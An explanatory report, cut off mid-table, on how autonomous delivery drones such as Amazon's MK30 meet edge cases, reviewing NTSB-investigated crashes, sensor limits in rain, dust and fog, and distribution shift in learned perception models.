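# Rare failures of AI in drones: how to find them, measure them and keep them from causing accidents

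## What a drone's software decides in flight, and what counts as an edge case

A drone is an aircraft with no one on board, together with the ground equipment, radio links and people that operate it. Companies and public agencies use drones to deliver parcels, spray crops, survey land and inspect power lines. A person still controls many of them, but a growing number fly themselves, using software to pick the route, keep the aircraft steady, look for obstacles and choose what to do when something breaks. This usually works well, but a drone with many good flights behind it can still hit a crane that isn't on its map or a thin cable hanging over a garden. Preventing such accidents, or judging whether someone else has prevented them, requires knowing which piece of software makes which decision and what engineers mean by an edge case.

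### One delivery, from launch to return

Amazon's MK30 is a useful example because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) described its flights in detail when it reviewed deliveries around Kansas City. According to the FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision for Environmental Assessment* (2026), the drone weighs about 78 pounds, carries up to 5 more, cruises at up to 73 miles an hour and serves addresses within 7.5 miles of its base. Amazon expects up to 1,000 delivery flights a day from each of two sites.

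Amazon's planning software makes the first decisions before takeoff. It assigns each flight, routes it and keeps it clear of the others, as the FAA explains in a similar review for Tampa. The software uses a detailed model of the area, and Uncrewed Systems' *Safety testing of Amazon UAVs* reports that the resulting paths avoid known obstacles such as buildings, bridges and power lines. If an obstacle is missing from the model, the software can't plan a route around it, and the drone has only its onboard sensors to help it avoid a collision.

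Once the drone is in the air, it has to work out where it is. This is state estimation: turning sensor readings into the drone's own position, height and speed. A common method is the Kalman filter, which alternates between predicting and correcting. In the version that Panda (2026), in *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery*, lays out, motion sensors push a prediction forward many times a second, and a slower satellite fix pulls it back into line:

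new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − predicted measurement)

The gain is a weight that is large when the filter is configured for a reliable sensor and small when it is configured for an unreliable one. Engineers write the filter by hand, without training data. It can still go wrong, because a false but plausible measurement distorts the estimate, which every later step uses in place of the true position.

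At cruising height, typically 180 to 377 feet, the drone must also detect the obstacles, ground and traffic around it. Its perception software does this with cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Amazon's testers checked this software by leaving a child's toy on the landing spot and flying an airplane and a helicopter at the drone, according to Flying's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action*.

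Perception is also where machine learning is used most often. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives visual detection of objects and landing markers as the typical case. A learned component is a part of the software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that someone wrote. To train a model to recognise washing lines, for example, developers show it many labelled images, and it adjusts until its answers match the labels. As a result, nobody can read the code to find out what the model will do with a washing line unlike any in those images.

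The planner takes the picture and the position estimate and chooses the path or velocity to fly next. Many planners are hand-written search procedures that compare candidate paths on a map and keep the best-scoring one that hits nothing. Others are trained, like the one in Panda's simulated drone, which learned by trial and error against a score. It receives twelve numbers (the offset to the goal, the offset to the nearest obstacle, that obstacle's velocity and the drone's own velocity, each in three dimensions) and outputs a velocity. A learned planner can therefore sit between a hand-written estimator and a hand-written controller, and it uses the estimator's output as if it were correct, even when it contains an error.

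The flight controller turns the chosen velocity into acceleration, then tilt, then thrust at each motor, in loops that run much faster than the planner's. Engineers usually write this part by hand. Jiang and colleagues describe PX4 and ArduPilot, two widely used autopilot packages, as the rule-based half of a typical drone.

At the address, the MK30 descends, opens its doors and drops the parcel from about 13 feet. If a person comes within 16.4 feet, it cancels the delivery. This limit may be a hand-written rule, but it only works if the drone's perception system detects the person. The drone then climbs and follows its set route home.

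When normal flight looks unsafe, the drone switches to a simpler action, called a fallback, such as hovering, returning, landing or opening a parachute. The fallback logic is commonly a hand-written list of conditions and responses. Amazon's testers disabled the main flight computer in the air to check that a backup would take over and bring the drone home. The FAA says the MK30 handles such contingencies "without operator input".

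All this makes the cause of a crash hard to identify. If a drone hits a wire, the map may have lacked the wire, the detector may have missed it, the estimated position may have been off by six feet, or the planner may have left too little clearance. Each fault needs a different repair, but the wreckage looks much the same.

### Why the person on the ground cannot do much about it

For most of the short history of commercial drones, the safeguard was a pilot watching the aircraft. Part 107, the US rules for small drones since 2016, requires the pilot to keep the drone within visual line of sight, close enough to see. The FAA's *Drone Integration Concept of Operations* (2025) traces this requirement to a principle from crewed aviation, that every pilot must see and avoid other aircraft. A delivery seven miles away requires flying beyond visual line of sight, where the pilot cannot do that.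 Operators currently need a waiver or exemption for such flights, but a proposed rule, Part 108, would make them routine. Congress gave the FAA until December 7, 2026 to finish the rule. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that it was still under federal review on December 3.

According to the FAA, the proposal would also move some responsibility for safe operation from humans to systems and from individuals to organisations. Under the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, a "flight coordinator" at a larger operator would oversee flights and step in when necessary. The coordinator would do so by issuing high-level commands through the automated system, not by flying the drone manually, according to DLA Piper (2025), a law firm that summarised the industry's objections to this point. The delivery company Wing already describes its flights as needing no human interaction,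 with each pilot overseeing many at once.

Current small-drone rules let one person fly only one drone at a time without a waiver (*GURU*, 2026), and under Part 108 the FAA would decide case by case how many one person may supervise. The best evidence for large numbers comes from *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024), a collaboration between Oregon State University and Wing. Pilots supervised 25 to 30 simulated drones in flight for an hour, and 80 to 100 in another session, while wearable sensors tracked their workload. Workload generally stayed in the normal range and did not differ significantly between conditions, and the paper concludes that the study debunked the theory that more drones mean worse performance.

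That seems a fair reading of their data for routine supervision, but it does not extend to rare failures. The "unexpected events" in the trials were passing crewed aircraft and a change in the weather, which the researchers describe as common on a normal shift, and the pilots knew roughly when the weather update would arrive. None of the planned events involved a drone doing something wrong. *GURU*, however, cites field studies in which one person supervised 100 robots of different types, but with a workload that repeatedly crossed the overload threshold. *FleetScape* (2026) points out that a larger fleet also forces the operator to switch attention between single drones and the whole mission, which can reduce awareness of both. Better displays may help. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), operators who received touch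 signals rated their awareness higher than those with a screen alone, without a higher workload.

Even an alert supervisor may not have time to help. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman estimates that a remote assistant for a self-driving car may need tens of seconds to grasp a complex scene. An MK30 at its top cruising speed covers about 1,070 feet in ten seconds. A person can still advise a hovering drone or ground a fleet when a storm approaches. But a drone closing on a cable has to rely on its software, which will not request help if it has not detected the cable. Koopman describes the same problem in cars, where machine learning tends to be overconfident in the cases where it should request help.

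### What counts as an edge case

Researchers have no agreed definition of an edge case. Panda acknowledges this and adds that existing studies mostly go by rarity and danger. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about thirty years, has done more than most to clarify the term, which covers three different ideas. He writes about cars, but most of his discussion also applies to drones.

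One kind of edge case is an event that is rare in the world, such as a hot-air balloon coming down across the delivery route. How often an operator meets such an event depends on how many flights it makes. Amazon's plan amounts to 365,000 flights a year from a single site, so an event that occurs once in 100,000 flights would happen there three or four times a year.

A situation can also be an edge case because it is unusual in the training data, even if it is common in the world. Lawns covered in fallen leaves are ordinary in Kansas City in November, but they are outside the training data of a landing-spot detector whose developers collected all their images in summer. Engineers call such a gap between training and use distribution shift. The unfamiliar situation need not be extreme. Koopman gives the example of a damp road, for a model trained only on dry roads and wet ones.

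An edge case can also be an extreme value of an ordinary condition, such as a wind speed of 40 knots. This is the older engineering sense of the term. A strong wind can make even a controller with no learned component fail, because the motors run out of thrust.

A case can have some of these properties without the others. A gale can be rare and extreme but unsurprising, because the builder has tested for it. Amazon describes pushing the MK30 to its limits and beyond for this purpose. The leafy lawn is neither rare nor extreme, but it may still cause a crash.

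Koopman also warns about new combinations of familiar things. A self-driving car should stop at a stop sign on a fixed pole and then drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign. Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but the right behaviour depends on how they are combined. Similarly, a delivery drone might encounter someone on a ladder beside the drop point. Its training data included people and ladders, but perhaps never a head ten feet off the ground. Koopman's main argument is that such combinations, though individually improbable, are so numerous that their total risk is too large to ignore, and he criticises companies that use "edge case" as an excuse.

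He himself defines edge cases as things that are under-represented in the training data or missing from it. He even says that a self-driving car that makes a mistake has by definition met one, unless its equipment was defective. This helps avoid arguments about whether a situation was "really" rare. But the definition has two weaknesses for drones. It identifies some edge cases only after the mistake, and it doesn't cover a hand-written estimator, which has no training data. It is better to define an edge case more broadly, as a situation that is rare or unusual for the drone and in which its software may behave unsafely. "Unusual for the drone" covers both scenes absent from the training images and situations that a programmer never thought of.

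### Inside the limits, outside them, and in the corner

A drone's operating conditions, or operational design domain, are the places, weather, light, traffic and tasks for which its makers or operators declare it fit. Amazon says the MK30 can fly in light rain, whereas its predecessor flew only in clear weather. Wind limits matter at least as much because, as AVweb's *Drone Delivery* explains, low-altitude wind is hard to predict and can overwhelm a small aircraft. In one part of the Oregon State trials, the reported wind rose from 12 to 22 knots, and the researchers expected pilots to pause operations.

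Suppose a drone's maker declares it fit for winds up to 20 knots, light rain, and drop points with at least 10 feet of clear space on every side. On a calm, dry day, it descends toward a spacious garden, and its perception software misclassifies the still surface of a pond as paving. The wind, rain and clearance are all within the declared limits, so this edge case lies inside the operating conditions and the maker is responsible for the error. On another day, a 35-knot gust arrives ahead of a thunderstorm. The drone is still on its route but is now outside its operating conditions, so its software has to detect the change and switch to a fallback.

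The most dangerous day combines 19 knots of wind, light rain and 11 feet of clearance, each of which the maker permits. Raindrops on the lens delay detection of the nearest branch, and the wind pushes the drone several feet sideways before the controller corrects for it. Eleven feet would have been enough in the wind or the rain alone, so a test programme that checks one limit at a time will pass this drone.

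### From fault to accident

A fault is a flaw in the software, hardware or data, such as a height filter that accepts any reading from its altitude sensor. It can remain harmless for years. A failure occurs when a part stops doing its job, as when a bad reading makes the drone compute a height that is ten feet wrong. If the drone then skims a roof and flies on, that is a near miss, a dangerous event that happens to harm no one. An incident is any event that disrupts a flight or makes it less safe, including a near miss or an unplanned landing in a park. An accident is an event that injures someone or damages something.

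These are working definitions, and regulators use their own. Under the proposed US rule, operators would report events including unplanned landings, losses of control or communication, and any operation that causes more than $500 of property damage. The FAA's summary doesn't list an event like the skimmed roof, although the fault behind it remains in the software for the next flight. Koopman says of such escapes that luck won't keep preventing accidents as the number of flights grows.

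## How unforeseen situations ended in crashes

Amazon's MK30 has the fullest public accident record of any self-flying delivery drone, largely because it has crashed in the United States, where a federal agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates civil aviation accidents and publishes its findings. In two of the crashes, the software's estimate of the drone's height was badly wrong. In most of the others, the drone flew into something, usually an ordinary object such as a crane or a cable. Investigators have described similar accidents with other civil and military drones, which suggests that these failures are not limited to one company.

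### Motors off at 217 feet

On the morning of December 16, 2024, an Amazon MK30 drone dropped a package at a dummy house at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. It flew back to its landing pad and cut the power to all six propellers while still 217 feet above the ground. The fall destroyed it. Four minutes later, a second MK30 cut its power at 183 feet. Claims Journal carried Bloomberg's reporting on the crashes in *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025).

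The NTSB attributed the loss of engine power to "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", according to the copy of its finding in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. NTSB documents reviewed by Bloomberg show that the lidar gave false readings, and the software registered a landing and shut down the propellers. That is the right response on the ground, where a spinning propeller can injure someone, so the drones could fall without any malfunction in the shutdown rule.

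The lidar measures distance by timing the echo of its laser pulse, so anything that returns an early echo can register as the ground. DroneDJ (2025) reports that the update had made the sensors more sensitive. The new settings may have accepted faint echoes that the old ones had ignored, such as those from raindrops just below the drone.

Amazon was testing the update when the two drones fell, so the test programme did expose the fault over a closed range rather than a residential area. But it did not catch the fault before the drones flew. Amazon says it draws up a long list of hazards and creates a test for each. This method depends on someone thinking of each hazard first. It also has trouble with updates, because a sensor that passed a rain test last month may fail the same test once its settings change.

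### The dispute over rain

Bloomberg says that the drones were flying through light rain and that, according to the NTSB, the update had made rain more likely to confuse the sensors. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day.

The conflict is hard to resolve. The accident record gives the weather as "VMC", meaning visibility and cloud were good enough for flying by sight, but light rain can fall in those conditions. Bloomberg had also reported months earlier that Amazon had traced the crashes to a software issue related to light rain, as GeekWire quoted in January 2025. Perhaps a shower crossed the range and missed the weather station, but that is a guess.

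If rain triggered the crash, it happened within the MK30's operating conditions, which include light rain, and engineers could reproduce it with a hose. If the air was dry, something else produced the false altitude, and a repair aimed at rain might not fix the fault. Both accounts agree on the false altitude and the software update, so those details are the most reliable.

### The dispute over the contact switches

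The MK30's predecessor, the MK27, detected landings with lidar and two squat switches, metal prongs on its underside that were pushed in when it touched down. One of Bloomberg's unnamed sources said its navigation system confirmed a landing only if two of these three sensors agreed. Amazon's engineers left the switches off the MK30.

A little arithmetic shows what such a vote is worth. Suppose that each sensor has a chance p of falsely signalling a landing during a flight, and that the three go wrong independently. A false landing then needs at least two errors:

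chance of a false landing = 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 3p² when p is small

If a lidar and two switches each fail independently on 1 in 10,000 flights, a majority vote among them fails on about 3 in 100 million. If rain is certain to make the lidar give a wrong reading, the vote fails only when at least one switch is also wrong, which happens on about 1 in 5,000 flights. The switches were valuable because they worked by touch, using a metal prong that rain does not push in. Three lidars would not offer this protection, because the same rain could make all of them give wrong readings. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one flaw defeats several sensors, safeguards or aircraft at once.

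Amazon spokesperson Kate Kudrna called Bloomberg's reporting misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that swapping one system for another would have prevented a past accident. She said that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, that the MK30 is safer and more reliable than earlier models, and that regulators had reviewed the design. She also said that Amazon now uses several sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading cannot cause an accident, but she declined to describe how they work.

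She has a point about hindsight, because switches can jam or break, and a design with switches would have had its own failures. Amazon may also have removed them because the MK30 drops its parcels from the air, whereas the MK27 was meant to be able to land in customers' gardens. That would be a reasonable motive, although nobody has confirmed it. But she didn't say when Amazon added the replacement. If it was already on the drones in December 2024, it failed to stop two shutdowns in four minutes. If Amazon added it afterwards, the drones flew that day without an adequate substitute. Either way, no other input overruled the false altitude, as two working switches would have done under the voting rule that Bloomberg's source described.

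None of this shows that a learned component failed. The OECD's *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the crashes to an "AI malfunction", but the entry is labelled as AI-generated. In its statement of the cause, the NTSB mentions an altitude indication and a software update. Altitude sensing and touchdown logic are usually hand-written, so more training images probably would not have prevented these two crashes.

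### Dust in Arizona and a cart in Oregon

On January 17, 2025, a month after the December crashes, Amazon voluntarily stopped its commercial deliveries to change the drone's software. Amazon said that after the MK30 began flying in the desert around Phoenix, the company found that airborne dust could interfere with the sensors and, in "extremely rare cases", produce inaccurate altitude data. It told GeekWire that the crashes were "not the primary reason" for the pause. The FAA approved the changes, including some to the altitude sensing, on March 12, and deliveries resumed in April.

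Amazon may well be right that the pause had a separate cause, but the two problems look closely related, since in both the drone could misjudge its height. Amazon has not linked the dust to any crash. It found the hazard while flying over customers in Arizona and paused to fix it. Testing at Pendleton had not revealed the hazard, because a test range exposes drones only to the air conditions that occur there.

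During the pause, Amazon lost another drone at Pendleton. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes a February 21 test of the MK30's "safe contingent land" function, in which the drone looks for a clear spot and lands early. Testers put a cart in the delivery area, and while the MK30 hovered above it, an employee flew another drone overhead. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended, as it should have, but it struck the cart and came to rest beside it. It then made an unplanned takeoff, began to oscillate and hit the ground.

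The drone responded to the hazard above it by descending, and hit the cart below. Koopman's warning about new combinations of familiar things applies here, although the testers had arranged this combination on purpose. The NTSB concluded that the accident happened because the drone failed to keep clear of an obstacle. It does not say whether the perception software failed to detect the cart or the planner did not account for it. Nor does it explain the second takeoff, which is arguably more worrying because a drone should stay on the ground after a fallback brings it down.

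### One crane, two drones

Later that year two MK30s on commercial flights hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. The NTSB's accounts of the two strikes, republished by the independent site NTSB Reports (2025), together give an unusually precise timeline.

| Time on October 1, 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a building site about 1.25 miles from Amazon's base |
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstruction |
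| 07:30 to 08:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 09:47 | The first drone leaves the base |
| 09:49 | The first drone hits the crane |
| 09:56 | The second drone leaves the base |
| 09:58 | The second drone hits the crane |

The planned route was at about 200 feet, and the crane operator estimated that the boom reached 197.3 feet. Amazon's crews scanned twice a day, in the morning and around midday, so a crane raised just after the first scan could stand in the drones' path for hours. At 06:58 this crane was on site but nobody had raised it yet, so the morning scan was not careless. But whoever planned the flights relied on that scan, which was out of date by 8 o'clock. The crane stood in the path for at least an hour and 49 minutes before the first strike.

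The drones' own sensors should have covered the gap, but neither drone avoided the boom, even though it was daylight, the wind was calm and visibility was ten miles. The cause is not in the records. The perception software may have missed the boom, detected it too late, or detected it correctly and passed it to a planner that did the wrong thing. Perception on drones often includes learned components, so it is reasonable to suspect a trained model, but the evidence does not prove that the Tolleson crashes were a failure of machine learning.

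The heights of the impacts are also puzzling. The crane operator put both at 150 to 165 feet, well below the planned route. According to NTSB Reports, the first drone's data end about 150 feet west of the crane, with the drone still at about 200 feet. The second drone dropped from about 200 feet to about 60 feet in four seconds, and its last recorded position was about 160 feet past the crane. Part of that drop probably followed the impact, but it may have started earlier, as an attempt to dive under the boom. The order of events is also unclear in FLYING's account.

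A third missing safeguard was a rule to hold all departures when a drone stops sending data. Such a rule would have saved the second aircraft, and it would have needed no clever software. The first drone's data stopped at 09:49:03, and the second drone left the base on the same route at 09:56:25, more than seven minutes later. The NTSB does not say what Amazon's staff at the base knew during those minutes.

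If each drone had a 99 percent chance of avoiding the boom, and the two chances were independent, two strikes in a row would be a 1-in-10,000 event. It is much more likely that the software failed nearly every time a drone approached this boom from that side. The drones were identical and used the same software and the same outdated survey, so they shared the same flaws and their chances of a strike were not independent. The Pendleton case, which involved two drones and one update, had already shown this. It is not known how many other drones flew past the crane that morning. If dozens passed it safely, the chance of a strike on each flight was lower than the two crashes suggest.

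The NTSB has not yet given a probable cause for the crane collision. It opened a Class 3 investigation, which looks for underlying safety issues, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*. The agency has since issued its factual reports. The collision was still under federal investigation in late November 2026, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Drone Crashes On Garage After Delivering Shampoo, Draws FAA Probe* (2026).

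### Cables over gardens

On November 18, 2025, an MK30 in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable as it climbed away from a delivery in a customer's garden. The strike damaged its propellers, but the fallback worked, unlike in the February test, and the drone made a safe contingent landing. Nobody was hurt. Amazon reported the event itself and paid for the cable.

Almost exactly a year later, it happened again and ended worse. On November 20, 2026, an MK30 delivered a bottle of shampoo to Jim Brennan in Huntington Woods, a Detroit suburb. As the drone started to climb, Brennan realised that it was directly under a wire, according to *Amazon Drone's Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong* (Kimmins, 2026). The drone hit the wire, a fiber-optic cable, and lost a propeller. It flew on into a neighbour's garage, tore up the shingles and got tangled in power lines. The utility had to cut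 the power briefly to remove it, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable and crashed*.

In both gardens, the drone hit a cable while climbing, although it had not touched the cable on its way down. Thin cables are hard for sensors to detect. Each drone may have drifted a few feet while it hovered, or the descent may have been a near miss that nobody noticed. An obvious safeguard would be for the drone to climb back along the path of its descent. No published record shows whether the MK30 tries to do this.

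The Huntington Woods crash also shows a limit of Amazon's tests for damaged propellers. In an "MEP out" test, engineers use software to stop a motor, its speed controller or a propeller and check that the drone can stay up and fly back to its launch site. They run this test repeatedly, including at the moment of delivery. But stopping a motor on command leaves the rest of the aircraft intact and level. A drone that passes may still fail when it hits a cable, which can tear off a propeller, jerk the drone sideways and perhaps hold on to it, all within a few feet of a roof.

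The FAA is investigating the Michigan crash. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026) says the NTSB is also investigating, but Slashdot's report says the NTSB was gathering information and had not decided whether to open its own investigation. Neither agency has published a cause, and no public document shows what, if anything, Amazon changed after Waco.

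Between these crashes, in February 2026, an MK30 hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, causing minimal damage, according to AVweb's *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building* (2026). None of these explanations fits that crash neatly, because an apartment building is not thin and has usually been standing for some time. The fault may therefore have been in the position estimate or the flight controls rather than in obstacle detection, but the investigators had not given a cause.

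### Similar failures at other operators

In June 2018 a British Army Watchkeeper surveillance drone had almost the reverse of the problem at Pendleton, where Amazon's software registered a landing that had not happened. The Watchkeeper touched down at an airfield in west Wales, but its software did not register contact with the ground and began an automatic climb for another attempt. The crew saw the drone heading off the runway onto the grass and cut the engine. By then it was in the air again, and it crashed into trees. The crew's intervention, meant as a safeguard, made things worse because the software had already changed the situation they were responding to.

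Facebook's Aquila, a solar-powered drone with the wingspan of an airliner, broke a wing while landing in Arizona in June 2016. The NTSB found that gusts had exceeded what the aircraft could handle. A gust lifted it above its planned descent path, and the autopilot lowered the nose to return to it. That raised the airspeed beyond the limit, and the wing failed. The autopilot was following the descent path as its engineers had designed it to, but in that wind, protecting the wing should have taken priority.

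In July 2023, an operator launched 500 small drones for a light show above the harbour at Docklands in Melbourne, and 427 of them were lost. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the wind exceeded the drones' limits and that the pilot had not recognised this. It was a common-cause failure because every drone was the same model in the same wind, so having 500 of them provided no safety. The wind speed was simply an extreme value, and a better check before launch could have prevented the losses.

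Investigators did not blame a learned component in any of these three accidents, or in any MK30 crash for which the NTSB has published a cause. One reason is that hand-written software still makes many of the decisions that can destroy a drone. Another reason may be that the published findings are too brief to distinguish one piece of software from another.

### Do motors, radio links and people cause most losses?

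A sceptic could accept all these cases and still call them a distraction, arguing that drones crash because motors fail, batteries die, radio links drop and people make mistakes, so safety money should go to those problems first.

*Exploring Civil Drone Accidents and Incidents to Help Prevent Potential Air Disasters* (Wild et al., 2016) examined 152 civil events over roughly ten years from 2006 and attributed about 64 percent to technical problems, often a broken radio link. By contrast, *Human Factors in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations* (Tvaryanas et al., 2006) found human causes in about 60 percent of 221 US military mishaps from an earlier decade.

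The objection is probably right for drones that a person flies by remote control, and both datasets consist largely of such drones. But crashes of delivery drones that fly themselves have a different mix of causes. A lost radio link is less dangerous if the drone can finish the flight without one, and there are no steering errors by a pilot. A larger share of crashes therefore comes from the software's own decisions, which these datasets hardly cover. Better motors and batteries would raise that share further, even if the software got no worse.

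Accident categories can also hide software failures. The NTSB's sentence on Pendleton ends with a loss of engine power, so a researcher who sorts accidents by what happened in the air could easily file it with the motor failures, although the motors did what the software commanded. The stated cause of the February 2025 crash is the drone's failure to keep clear of an obstacle, and the operator reported no mechanical fault. Yet the report's findings include "Aircraft control - Pilot" under "Personnel issues", so anyone who counts accidents by those codes will count this one as human error. The Huntington Woods drone lost a propeller, which could be classed as a hardware failure if the cause of the loss is ignored.

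Hardware and software failures can combine in one accident. A motor failure is often the start, and the software then has to respond to it. In September 2024, according to FLYING, two of Amazon's MK30 drones collided at Pendleton while the company was testing how they fly with an engine out.

### What the accident records leave out

A count of crashes is hard to interpret without a count of flights. When FLYING reported on the Waco strike in November 2025, Amazon's last public figure for its drone deliveries was from 2023, when the total had passed 100. Nobody outside the company could therefore calculate a failure rate from the Tolleson and Waco incidents.

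After the Michigan crash, Amazon reported nearly 6,000 flights a day according to Slashdot, or nearly 6,000 deliveries a day according to Kimmins. The two differ if some flights are tests or return with the parcel still on board. Amazon also said it had delivered "hundreds of thousands of packages this year". The reports described here include two crashes of MK30s in commercial service in 2026, at Richardson and Huntington Woods. If the total lies between 200,000 and a million deliveries, that makes one crash per 100,000 to 500,000 deliveries. The true rate could be higher, because this estimate includes only crashes that became public.

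News reports are a biased sample of drone crashes because they tend to cover the ones that someone saw or filmed. CNBC obtained video of the Waco strike, a resident filmed the drone at Richardson, and Brennan was standing in his garden. If a drone brushes a cable over an empty yard and flies home, the incident may never become public. Home deliveries have many more witnesses than crop spraying or pipeline surveys, so news reports probably overstate the share of accidents that involve deliveries.

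Some events that come to light never get a full investigation. The NTSB classed the Waco strike as a "non-action event" and left it to the FAA. For the February 2025 crash, it published a five-page report without sending anyone to the scene. Larger military drones can get closer attention. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2025) covers a single MQ-9A mishap in the Mediterranean Sea, which happened on the same day as the two Pendleton crashes. Spending less on investigating accidents that cause little damage is sensible, but the amount of damage is a poor guide to how much an investigation could teach. The Waco strike damaged only a few propellers and a cable, but a year later another MK30 climbed into a different cable and came down on a garage.

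## Why the software breaks on unusual inputs

The published findings on the MK30 crashes rarely show which piece of software was at fault, but researchers have measured how each piece can fail. Fixing one kind of failure usually doesn't fix the others. A camera may record too little of a cable for any software to find it. A trained model may misread a clear picture, a filter may accept a false position, and a planner may turn a small error into a large wrong move.

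### What the sensors fail to record

Some edge cases begin before any software runs. A 1 cm cable is a good example, because simple geometry gives its size in a picture. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AerialMetric*, photographed land from a drone with a camera 5,472 pixels wide and an 83-degree field of view. At a distance d, that camera covers a strip of this width:

width = 2 × d × tan(41.5°)

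At 20 m the strip is 35.4 m wide, so the picture has 155 pixels per metre and the cable is about 1.5 pixels wide. But neural networks usually work on a smaller copy of the picture, because the full one takes too long to process. In *UCorr*, Kolbeinsson and Mikolajczyk (2025) shrank their pictures to 853 pixels across, which would make the cable a quarter of a pixel wide. If the software averages neighbouring pixels when shrinking the picture, the cable fades into the hedge behind it. If it keeps one pixel and drops its neighbours, the cable breaks into dots. At this reduced size, the cable is a full pixel wide only within 4.8 m of the camera.

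Kolbeinsson and Mikolajczyk trained a model on 300 simulated flights to find wires and estimate their distance, then tested it on 40 others. It found 60.5 percent of the wire pixels, compared with 22 percent for a hand-written edge detector, but only about a quarter of the pixels it marked as wire were wire. Its distance estimates were off by 56 percent on average for wires, compared with 13 percent for the whole picture, so a wire 10 m away might be estimated at 4 m or 16 m.

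Missing 40 percent of the pixels is less serious than missing 40 percent of the wires, since software can join up a broken line. The false alarms are a bigger problem, because a drone that avoided everything this model marked might never be able to descend into a garden with trees. Kolbeinsson and Mikolajczyk used simulated flights because no real aerial dataset labelled both wires and their exact distances, so performance on real wires may also differ.

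Event cameras, whose pixels report only changes in brightness, may help. *Skyshield* (2025) uses one to detect steel wire 0.86 mm thick and kite string 0.33 mm thick. It beat two hand-written line detectors, but these are easy to beat, given how badly the edge detector did on the simulated flights.

Wires are even harder to see in the dark. A camera compensates for low light with a longer exposure, during which the drone keeps moving. At 10 metres a second, it travels 33 cm in a thirtieth of a second. If its camera points down at a cable that crosses the flight path 20 m below, the cable smears across about 50 pixels of the full-size picture, leaving each pixel with about 3 percent of the cable's contrast. Glare overexposes the pixels until they all turn white. A lamp on the drone helps in clean air, but in dust or haze it lights up the particles in front of the lens and causes glare.

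Other sensors miss different things. Light passes through glass, so cameras and lidar often measure what is behind it. Radar works well in fog but detects plastics poorly. Velmurugan, Brush and colleagues (2026), in *Saranga*, stretched clear film less than 0.02 mm thick across a test course, and a radar of the kind found in cars could not detect it. They then flew a palm-sized drone that avoids obstacles by ultrasound, as a bat does. It completed all 20 flights in near darkness and 18 of 20 in dense fog, but only 17 of 22 past the clear film and 15 of 20 in artificial snow. Its ultrasound also has a range of just 1.66 m, which is enough for a drone flying at 2 m per second, but an MK30 at cruising speed would cover that distance in a twentieth of a second.

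In rain and dust, lidar has to deal with too many echoes. It converts the delay of each echo into a distance:

distance = speed of light × time ÷ 2

The echo from the ground 60 m below arrives after 400 nanoseconds. A raindrop 1 m below the sensor returns a much weaker echo after 7 nanoseconds. Software that accepts the first echo above a low threshold will report the raindrop as the ground, as may have happened to the MK30s at Pendleton. Engineers can raise the threshold or discard weak echoes that arrive early. But a thin cable also returns a weak, early echo, so a filter that removes rain can remove cables too.

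### Pictures unlike the training data

A trained model can also fail on a sharp image. Training adjusts millions of numbers inside the model until its answers fit the training images, but does not limit its answers for other kinds of images. Distribution shift, a difference between the training images and the images the model processes in use, can therefore cause errors of almost any size.

ZoeDepth and DepthPro, two models that estimate distance from a single picture, can make very large errors on aerial pictures. Researchers commonly score such models by the share of pixels whose estimate is within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. Song and colleagues found that both models scored 92 percent on a standard set of indoor pictures and 0.0 percent on aerial pictures of cities. In one example, the ground was 185 m away and the models put it at about 2 m. Song and colleagues attribute the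 failure to training on indoor and street-level pictures. The nearest ground in those pictures is usually a couple of metres from the camera, which probably explains the 2 m estimate. Landing software that used this estimate would treat a drone at 185 m as almost on the ground.

Nothing in the output need reveal that anything is wrong. A model that sorts pictures into categories computes a score for each category and turns the scores into percentages. With two categories, paving and grass, the usual formula is:

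confidence in paving = e^(paving score) ÷ (e^(paving score) + e^(grass score))

Suppose a picture of real paving gets a paving score of 6 and a grass score of 2, which gives a 98.2 percent confidence in paving. The next picture shows a still pond whose surface is smoother and greyer than any paving in the training images. If the model has come to associate smooth and grey with paving, both scores might double, to 12 and 4, raising the confidence to 99.97 percent, higher than for the real paving. The percentages must add up to 100 across the available categories, and the formula contains no term for how far a picture lies from the training data. Developers can add a category for water, but the model may then make the same mistake with something else, such as a glass roof.

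Models that search a picture for objects can also fail by reporting nothing, and fog often causes this. An object's contrast falls exponentially with distance in fog, so a fog that leaves a third of the contrast at 20 m leaves a ninth at 40 m. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) tested the effect by adding ten levels of artificial fog to videos of drones filmed from the ground. They trained one detector on clear pictures only and an identical one on an equal mix of clear and foggy pictures. They scored each detector from 0 to 1, with higher scores for finding more of the drones and drawing tighter boxes around them.

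| Fog density setting | Detector trained on clear pictures | Detector trained on clear and foggy pictures |
|---|---|---|
| No fog | 0.567 | 0.515 |
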